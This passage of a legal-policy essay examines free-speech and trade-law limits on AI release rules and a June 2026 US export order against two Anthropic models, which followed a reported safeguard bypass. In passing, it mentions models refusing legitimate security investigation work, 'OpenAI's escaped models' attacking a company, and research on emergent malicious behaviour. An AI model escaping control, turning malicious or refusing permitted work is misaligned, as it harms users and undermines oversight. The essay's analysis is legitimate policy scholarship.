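The encryption cases have different implications for different parts of a frontier model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. The weights are instructions to a machine, so they are closer to object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), which *Bernstein* did not cover. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans express an architect's ideas but whose lift shafts are purely functional.

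The comparison is weaker for open weights than they suggest. Researchers download published weights, alter them, examine them for evidence of how the model reasons, and publish their findings. This closely resembles the exchange among programmers that the Sixth Circuit protected in *Junger*, although no one reads weights the way they read code. A court could easily hold that publishing weights is partly expressive.

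A model's outputs raise a different question, because a chatbot's answers are plainly language. Companies have speech rights because they are associations of people, which a model is not. But a person who uses a model to write a leaflet is speaking through it, and readers have rights of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by mail, even though the foreign writers had no speech rights themselves. Some scholars, including Peter Salib, argue that AI outputs are not protected speech.

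Courts have said little so far about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a mother's suit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The company claimed First Amendment protection. Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

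According to the law firm Jones Walker, a federal judge in 2026 permanently barred the government from penalising Anthropic as a supplier, partly because the penalties were retaliation for the company's own public statements about how its technology should be used. Under this ruling, a regulator with good evidence against a model could still lose if its real motive was to punish the developer.

### Licences, bans and secrecy

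If some part of a model is speech, the form of the restriction matters a great deal, because American courts distrust prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens, more than punishment afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

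In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin agreed that the government had met that test and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court ruled on the order. Mark and Scher conclude that a law classifying AI research as secret would need the same kind of proof. Officials have no demonstration of an AI catastrophe comparable to what they knew about the hydrogen bomb.

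A licensing system for speech is a milder prior restraint, because the author can publish once an official approves. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and must prove that the film is unprotected, and that a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. Later cases added that officials need clear standards for approval.

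The burden rule conflicts with most precautionary licensing. An official who is merely unconvinced must refuse approval under *Blaise* but would have to grant it under *Freedman*. Which rule applies to AI depends largely on whether a court regards the licence as content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what people want to say. In a 2002 case about permits for rallies in Chicago's parks, the Court held that such a licence needs clear standards and access to a court, but does not have to meet the burden rule.

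A restriction is content-neutral if it regulates something other than the message, such as the time of a concert or the effect of a program. It then faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important interest and must not burden much more speech than it needs to. A content-based restriction faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it. Release rules could fall into several of these categories:

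| Rule | Likely treatment | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of weights above a set hacking score | Content-neutral control of what software does | An important interest and a reasonable fit |
| Licence for a hosted model, based on its abilities | Licensing, probably content-neutral | The same, plus clear standards and access to a court |
| Duty to block answers about making weapons | Content-based | A compelling interest and a narrow rule |
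| Approval that depends on a model's political opinions | Discrimination against a viewpoint | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Secrecy for AI research | Classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Mark and Scher warn that the first two rows are less secure than they look. Evaluators test models by reading text, so a judge might see a test of dangerous answers as a rule about content. They also cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. If safety training can change a model's answers on other subjects, a developer could argue that compulsory safety tests reshape lawful speech. This is the strongest objection to treating the tests as neutral, but it has less force against a licence based on testing whether a model can break into a network, which lets the developer decide how to train it.

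Calling the release of a model a "service" would not avoid the free-speech problem. A federal judge in New York permanently blocked an executive order that penalised services to sanctioned people connected with the International Criminal Court. The government said that it does not sanction protected speech, but the judge refused to rely on its "professions of good will", according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*.

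### How much uncertainty the First Amendment allows

In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that even under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". The EU court used almost the same words about virginiamycin. Strict scrutiny is much harder to satisfy. In 2011 the Court applied it to a California law restricting the sale of violent video games to children. It held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice", which is close to the reverse of the precautionary principle.

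Judges relax both standards in national security cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the teaching would lead to an attack. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted a reasonable inference that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so.

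A rule against releasing models that can break into hospital networks would probably be upheld on that reasoning, since researchers have measured the capability and the government would be targeting what the software does. A rule based on permanent loss of control would be harder to defend. Free speech law affects how release rules based on dangerous abilities are written more than whether they are allowed. It does bar the government from basing approval on opinions, and on present evidence it would probably also block general secrecy rules for AI research. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression, but judges would deal with a free speech objection mainly by asking whether the restriction was proportionate.

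### Which trade agreement covers a model

The SPS Agreement supplied most of the case law on scientific assessment and provisional measures, but it covers only risks from pests, diseases carried by animals or plants, and additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food or feed. It does not cover the risk that a model will write attack code. A government might argue that it covers a model that helps people design plant diseases, but the restriction would be on software, several steps away from any infected crop.

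Two other WTO agreements could apply. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers compulsory rules about the characteristics of goods, so it would cover rules on a robot or laptop sold with a model inside. The General Agreement on Trade in Services covers services supplied across borders, which fits a hosted model. Governments have never settled whether a download counts as a good or a service, so it is unclear which agreement would cover open weights.

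Suppose Canada barred any frontier model until a Canadian office had tested its hacking ability, and the United States complained. For models sold inside devices, Article 2.2 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids rules "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". Legitimate objectives include national security and human safety. The United States would have to propose a less restrictive rule that protected Canadians equally well. It would probably do best to propose that Canada accept test results from a trusted American laboratory. Canada would then need a reason to refuse, such as evidence that the tests had missed something.

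Governments that challenge a measure under trade rules rarely win by proposing alternatives that are plausible but less effective. Four governments challenged Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, suggesting alternatives such as higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buyers. They lost in 2018, and an appeal failed in 2020.

For hosted models, the first question is whether Canada has promised to open the relevant market. Governments made most of their services commitments in the 1990s, before companies sold access to AI chatbots. In 2009 the Appellate Body read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings as covering music sold online, so an old commitment on computer services might cover an AI model. If it did, and the testing rule broke it, Canada would turn to Article XIV of the services agreement, which allows measures necessary to protect public order or human life and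 health. Public order covers only "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, and under Article XIV Canada would have to show that the rule was necessary.

Article XIV also forbids arbitrary discrimination. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that American bans on internet gambling were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that the bans applied equally to domestic companies that took online bets on horse races. Canada would have the same problem if it tested American models but let a Canadian developer release an equally capable one untested.

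### Precaution without a provisional clause

Neither agreement has an equivalent of SPS Article 5.7, which excuses provisional measures adopted on insufficient evidence, so a government could not defend a restriction simply by showing that it was temporary and under study. This matters less than it might seem, because Article 5.7 is an exception to a duty to have sufficient scientific evidence, and neither agreement contains that duty. TBT Article 2.2 only lists "available scientific and technical information" among the things to consider.

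In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos under a similar exception in the WTO's main agreement on goods. It held that France did not have to quantify the risk and could rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion. Canada could probably defend a short hold on the same basis. A longer hold would be harder to defend, because it would have to remain necessary and a tribunal would ask what testing had found.

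The USMCA could restrict Canada more directly. Its digital trade chapter bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale, except when a regulator needs it for a specific investigation, inspection or similar purpose. A routine demand for the code of every new model might not fall under that exception. It is also unclear whether model weights count as source code, for much the same reasons as in the First Amendment debate.

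### The security exceptions

A government may also rely on the similar security exceptions in the agreements on goods and services. These allow any action that the government "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or takes place during war or "other emergency in international relations".

For decades some governments, including the United States, maintained that the words "it considers" left the whole matter to the government concerned. A WTO panel rejected this in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), where Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it defined to include armed conflict and serious international tension but not ordinary political or economic disputes. It found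 that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 qualified. It ruled for Russia, leaving it to define its own security interests as long as it did so in good faith and its measures were a plausible way to protect them. The panel also said that a government must explain what it is protecting more precisely when the emergency is further from war.

In 2022 other panels used the same approach to rule against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had justified the tariffs on security grounds, but the panels found no emergency.

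This exception suits an order that keeps a model from a hostile state's military, but it fits a general release rule poorly, because a fear that criminals anywhere may misuse a model is not an emergency between countries. Canada could not plausibly claim such an emergency with the United States merely because American companies make the most capable models. However, governments may see frontier AI itself as a source of heightened international tension, and a panel might hesitate to contradict several of them on a question of war and peace.

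The United States appealed the steel rulings to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeals, so the rulings have no legal effect. Either side could block a ruling in the same way in the dispute about Canadian testing. Canada, the EU, China and others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, so a Chinese complaint about a Canadian rule could still end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined that agreement, and most frontier developers are American. Trade law may influence how a careful government drafts its release rule, but it cannot currently block a rule that the US government opposes. An American developer would have more success asking its government to threaten tariffs.

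## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of what people might do with them, before anyone had shown that a user had done it. No court ruled on the order. The doctrines from the precaution cases can still be applied to it, but officials have published too little to settle several points.

### Eighteen days in June

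Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations secure their software with its strongest models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, quotes "Until further notice" from the letter and describes a threat of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable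 way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The department acted after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Two weeks of talks followed, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until the department withdrew the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and had promised to cooperate more closely with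 the government on future models.

### Two accounts of one report

David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, officials issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

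Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control arm, testified to a House committee in July. A congresswoman asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

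Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, called the bypass narrow and said it had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the order ended, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had since tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

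Anthropic had a financial interest in calling the fault minor, since investors had valued it at $965 billion in May and it had filed papers to sell shares to the public. Its comparison with other models deserves more weight than its description of the fault as minor, because it named the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, so anyone who has Amazon's report could repeat the test. Amazon had little to gain from exaggerating the fault, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing.

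The comparison shows that the examples tried in the report were nothing special, but not whether the same bypass could have unlocked Fable 5's stronger abilities. If it could, a tie with Haiku on the easy tasks proves little. Anthropic says it could not, and that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its safeguards block to leave a margin of safety. CAISI could settle the question but has published nothing on it.

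### The statute and the rule behind the letter

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, as numbered in the US Code, lets the department control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, if necessary by sending a single company a letter saying it needs a licence. A regulation on military intelligence allows the same kind of letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or a few other listed countries.

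Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Neither power clearly authorizes the order. Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, covers only technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. It is unclear whether frontier models had been identified that way, and four House members from both parties asked Lutnick about it on 18 June. Kessler later said that officials had held no interagency review of the letter and did not need one.

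Section 4817 also directs the Secretary to consider which countries and users a control should cover, and the regulation concerns spies in listed countries. The order, however, covered all foreigners worldwide, including Canadian programmers at a legal-software company. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services some basis in the public record, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on the basis of that fear.

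### Whether using a model is exporting it

A person who uses a hosted model sends it a question and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Export law clearly covers sending weights abroad more fully than it covers this kind of use.

Until June, the department held that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown found still posted on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. This suggests that members thought the department did not already have that power.

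Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the technology is actually released. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not release. The rule also excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code.

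The department's best reply is that access would gradually transfer the technology through distillation, in which a laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay treats distillation as no different from reverse-engineering object code. That understates the risk, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories already do it. But a worry about distillation would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on one Canadian's questions. Rozenshtein suggests treating a model's dangerous answers as controlled technology in their own right. Lutnick's letter instead controlled the models and mentioned no category of answers.

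On the existing rules the critics have the better of this argument. A court might never have reached it.

### What a court could have reviewed

The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts nearly everything done under the Export Control Reform Act from the arbitrary-and-capricious test and from the usual rules on public comment and hearings. That leaves challengers with a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers.

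Such claims almost always fail. A textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang brought one in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), after the department barred it from receiving American exports over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute allowed such listings only for dangers like weapons and terrorism. Judge Katsas wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that an agency must do more than misread a statute; it must plainly violate a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. He added that judges give the agency extra deference on national security, and quoted an earlier description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The company lost, largely because the Act also lets the Secretary take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

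Katsas also doubted that an agency acts beyond its powers merely by breaking its own regulations. If he is right, the best arguments against the Anthropic order are weaker, because the advisory opinions, the 2016 explanation and the object-code rule all came from the department, not Congress. A challenger would do better with a sentence in section 4817 itself, under which the Secretary "may not control" anything described in a provision of the emergency-powers law. That provision protects informational materials, such as books and films, from trade bans. Section 4817 incorporates the protection by cross-reference, although the Harvard essay treats it as missing from export-control law. The challenger would still have to persuade a judge that a model or its answers are informational materials. Even then, the government could rely on the military-intelligence rule, to which the exception does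 not apply.

Constitutional claims, like the one Ralls won over its wind farms, would probably stay open as well.

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had programmers in Canada who lost the model they worked with. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, based on the argument that a company can't win back the competitive ground it loses during a suspension. The department withdrew the order a week later and Legion dropped the case, so no judge decided whether remote access is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in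 Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" is an advocate's exaggeration, because there was at least Amazon's report.

### The evidence of danger

The order would very likely pass the *Pfizer* threshold, which rules out only measures based on conjecture. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A credible report of a gap in the safeguards that keep the public from using that ability is about as concrete as the rat study that ministers had on virginiamycin.

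The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns a narrower question, whether the models might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Officials have released no evidence on that question. Lutnick's second letter mentioned "diversion risks" without describing them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

It is also hard to explain why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable 5, whereas Mythos 5 relied on vetting its users. Officials may have had a separate worry, perhaps about foreign partners or stolen accounts, but they have not said so. Lutnick restored Mythos 5 first, although the repair Anthropic later described was to Fable 5.

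### The missing assessment

Europe lost the beef hormones case because its studies did not address the specific risk at issue. Amazon's researchers avoided that problem by testing the restricted model with the safeguards users encountered, and a government may rely on research done by others.

A report that someone got past a safeguard does not show what a criminal or a spy would gain by it unless it compares the model with the tools they already have. Anthropic made such a comparison after the order, but it is unknown whether the department made one before. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House letter of 18 June, asked about this, requesting the technical evaluations, the names of those who took part in them, and any results for other companies' models.

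Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI has not confirmed that description. If Anthropic is right, the office that Kessler named as the department's assessor thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate. The two views are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious flaw. But under *Pfizer*, officials who depart from their own experts have to give reasons of equal scientific weight.

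### Who had to convince whom

Under *Artegodan*, an authority must prove its grounds before it withdraws an approved product. Fable 5 had no approval, because American law does not require one, but some of the same considerations apply. Customers had built their work around the model within days, and Anthropic says US officials and AISI had helped to test its safeguards before the launch. Amazon's report was new evidence, which a regulator needs to reopen a question of this kind.

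On paper, Anthropic carried almost the whole burden of proof. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, officials review licence applications "with a presumption of denial". Anthropic, which says it has hundreds of millions of users, would have had to overcome that presumption to serve its foreign customers, but it negotiated instead.

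Nobody outside the talks knows what Anthropic had to prove. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly any company could release a new model. That is correct if any bypass is enough, since AISI has bypassed every system's safeguards. Sacks implied that a recall would require a more serious bypass, one that yields something like a weapon. Lutnick stated neither standard. The way the order ended is better evidence of what the department required. By Anthropic's own figure, the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but this is little evidence of how it would handle techniques nobody has found yet. The department evidently accepted the repair of a known fault without requiring proof that no others exist, which no developer could have supplied.

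### A ban on foreigners that reached everyone

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that cloud services do not ask users their nationality, that users can easily disguise their location, and that an American could pass the answers on to someone else. The order did not target American criminals, and in practice it stopped them too only because Anthropic could not comply with it as written.

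Whether a milder measure would have worked depends mostly on what happened before 5:21 that Friday. If Sacks is right, officials first asked Anthropic for a repair and it refused, which is the strongest point in the government's favour. Bove, citing Politico, also mentions requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no such request and says the government had offered only verbal evidence. The House members asked when officials first raised their concern and how long the company had to fix it. The necessity of the order can't be judged without those answers.

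Even if Anthropic did refuse, Lutnick had narrower options. He could have ordered a halt to Fable 5 alone. He could also have exempted the company's foreign staff from the start instead of two weeks later. Rozenshtein warned that some of those employees might be the researchers needed for the repair.

*BASF Agro* requires officials to consider the consequences of a restriction before they impose it, and no public document shows that anyone did so here. The order cut off access for AISI, one of the few independent bodies able to test the models' safety, while it was evaluating both of them. Anthropic says that the new classifier used in the repair more often blocks harmless requests in routine coding. Five U.S. senators (2026) wrote on 3 August that a company attacked by OpenAI's escaped models in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing the work. That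 resulted from safeguards in general rather than from this order, but the asbestos judges told regulators to consider this kind of substitution.

The best general defence of the order is that a sweeping suspension is the conservative move, because officials stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Loveless sets out this view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the process, also allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The case for stopping first easily justifies a suspension lasting a weekend, but to justify each week after that, officials needed to know more than they did on the Friday.

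### One developer's models

Anthropic complained that the order was inconsistent because GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale, could do what Fable 5 had done. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The model under Fable 5's safeguards was stronger than its rivals, so a hole in them might expose more. That would be a reasonable defense of the order, but the department did not offer it, and it depends on how far the bypass could go, which is untested.

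In the trade cases, unequal treatment counted against a government mainly when it served some other purpose, and there is some evidence of another purpose here. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in February and March the president and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, blacklisted it as a supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge who had temporarily blocked those measures earlier ruled in August that they were unlawful. When the export order came, Hegseth wrote of the earlier break with the company that "every passing day proves why that was the right move".

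But Hegseth did not issue the export order, so his delight at it is weak evidence of why another department did. Within two weeks, officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Kessler told Congress that the Anthropic restrictions were a step towards objective standards across government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). The unequal treatment on 12 June looks real, but an improper motive remains unproven.

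### Until further notice

The order met the four conditions of SPS Article 5.7 much better in practice than on paper. Lutnick's letter set no end date, identified no question for research and gave no test for lifting the restriction. Yet officials and the company examined the evidence together, access began to return after 14 days, and the order ended after 18. By comparison, Japan took almost four years over its fruit restrictions. A smaller developer without daily access to the department might have waited longer, since the letter did not require anyone to act quickly.

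The terms for lifting the order are more troubling. The classifier dealt with the fault, but Anthropic also undertook to give government testers early access to its strongest future models, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These may be excellent ideas, and the company presents them as its own proposals. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick listed its commitment to work with the government on standards and releases among the signs of progress. No public evidence shows whether officials made such promises a condition. If they did, they were using a temporary safety measure as leverage over products that did not yet exist. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved partners "at any time".

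### A letter without reasons

Under the EU's microscope ruling, officials must hear the affected party and give reasons for their decisions. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted them. American law may well have allowed this, because of the exemption from ordinary review.

The measures in the Pentagon dispute were open to review, so the government had to give the judge its file. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that "The record is slim." Because of the exemption from review, nobody outside the government knows how much evidence the Commerce Department's file on Fable 5 contains.

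The five senators accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers, but asked how a company could present technical evidence in its defence, what would make officials lift a restriction, and how officials would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable ability. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. If officials had explained the June order in those terms, outsiders could have checked it. The scale would apply to the companies drafting it, so a regulator should not simply adopt it.

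### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 25 June, with Fable 5 still switched off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began the next day with about 20 partners. In a memo quoted by Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

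The evidence of danger from GPT‑5.6 Sol was weaker than for Fable 5, since nobody had reported a bypass. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. It therefore stayed below the company's critical threshold for hacking. But on one benchmark of exploiting flaws, it was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. This evidence makes the risk more than hypothetical. The case for a short hold is also stronger before a release than after it, because outsiders have had little chance to assess the model.

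In other respects this restriction compares well with the order against Anthropic. Nobody lost a service they were already using. The 20 partners could use the model during testing, and officials tested the same model they were holding back. Thirteen days is also well within the 30 that Executive Order 14409 allows for its voluntary review. OpenAI still objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the "long-term default".

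The government has explained the preview less well than the order. Lutnick at least signed a letter that a court could have read, whereas OpenAI received a request. The government has not published its evidence, its grounds for choosing the 20 partners, or the results that satisfied it.

### Whether the framework is a licence

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that officials had given the launch a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its preview as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic.

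Critics on the left and the right think the word "voluntary" has lost its meaning. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute critique, Londoño (2026) points out that a drug regulator must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, but in this case nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The Center for American Progress worries that, without published rules for early access, an administration could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's.

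The White House is right about the law, because OpenAI would have broken no rule by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The practical question is what happens to a company that declines, and Kessler was unusually candid about it. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered, according to S&P Global, that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies that ignore the executive order's voluntary route now know this.

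That threat is limited in two ways that a real licensing law would not be. It rests on the disputed claim that remote use is an export, which a developer with more to lose than Legion and less reason to settle than Anthropic may challenge in court. Such an order also restricts only foreigners' access, so a company that could verify its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans and would lose only part of its market.

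The threat is weakest for open-weight models. According to the Harvard essay, the export rules do not cover software that has already spread widely, so once a developer has published a model's weights, a letter like Lutnick's may have nothing left to control. Officials would have to learn of such a release in advance to stop it, and a voluntary review gives them that warning only about developers who choose to take part.
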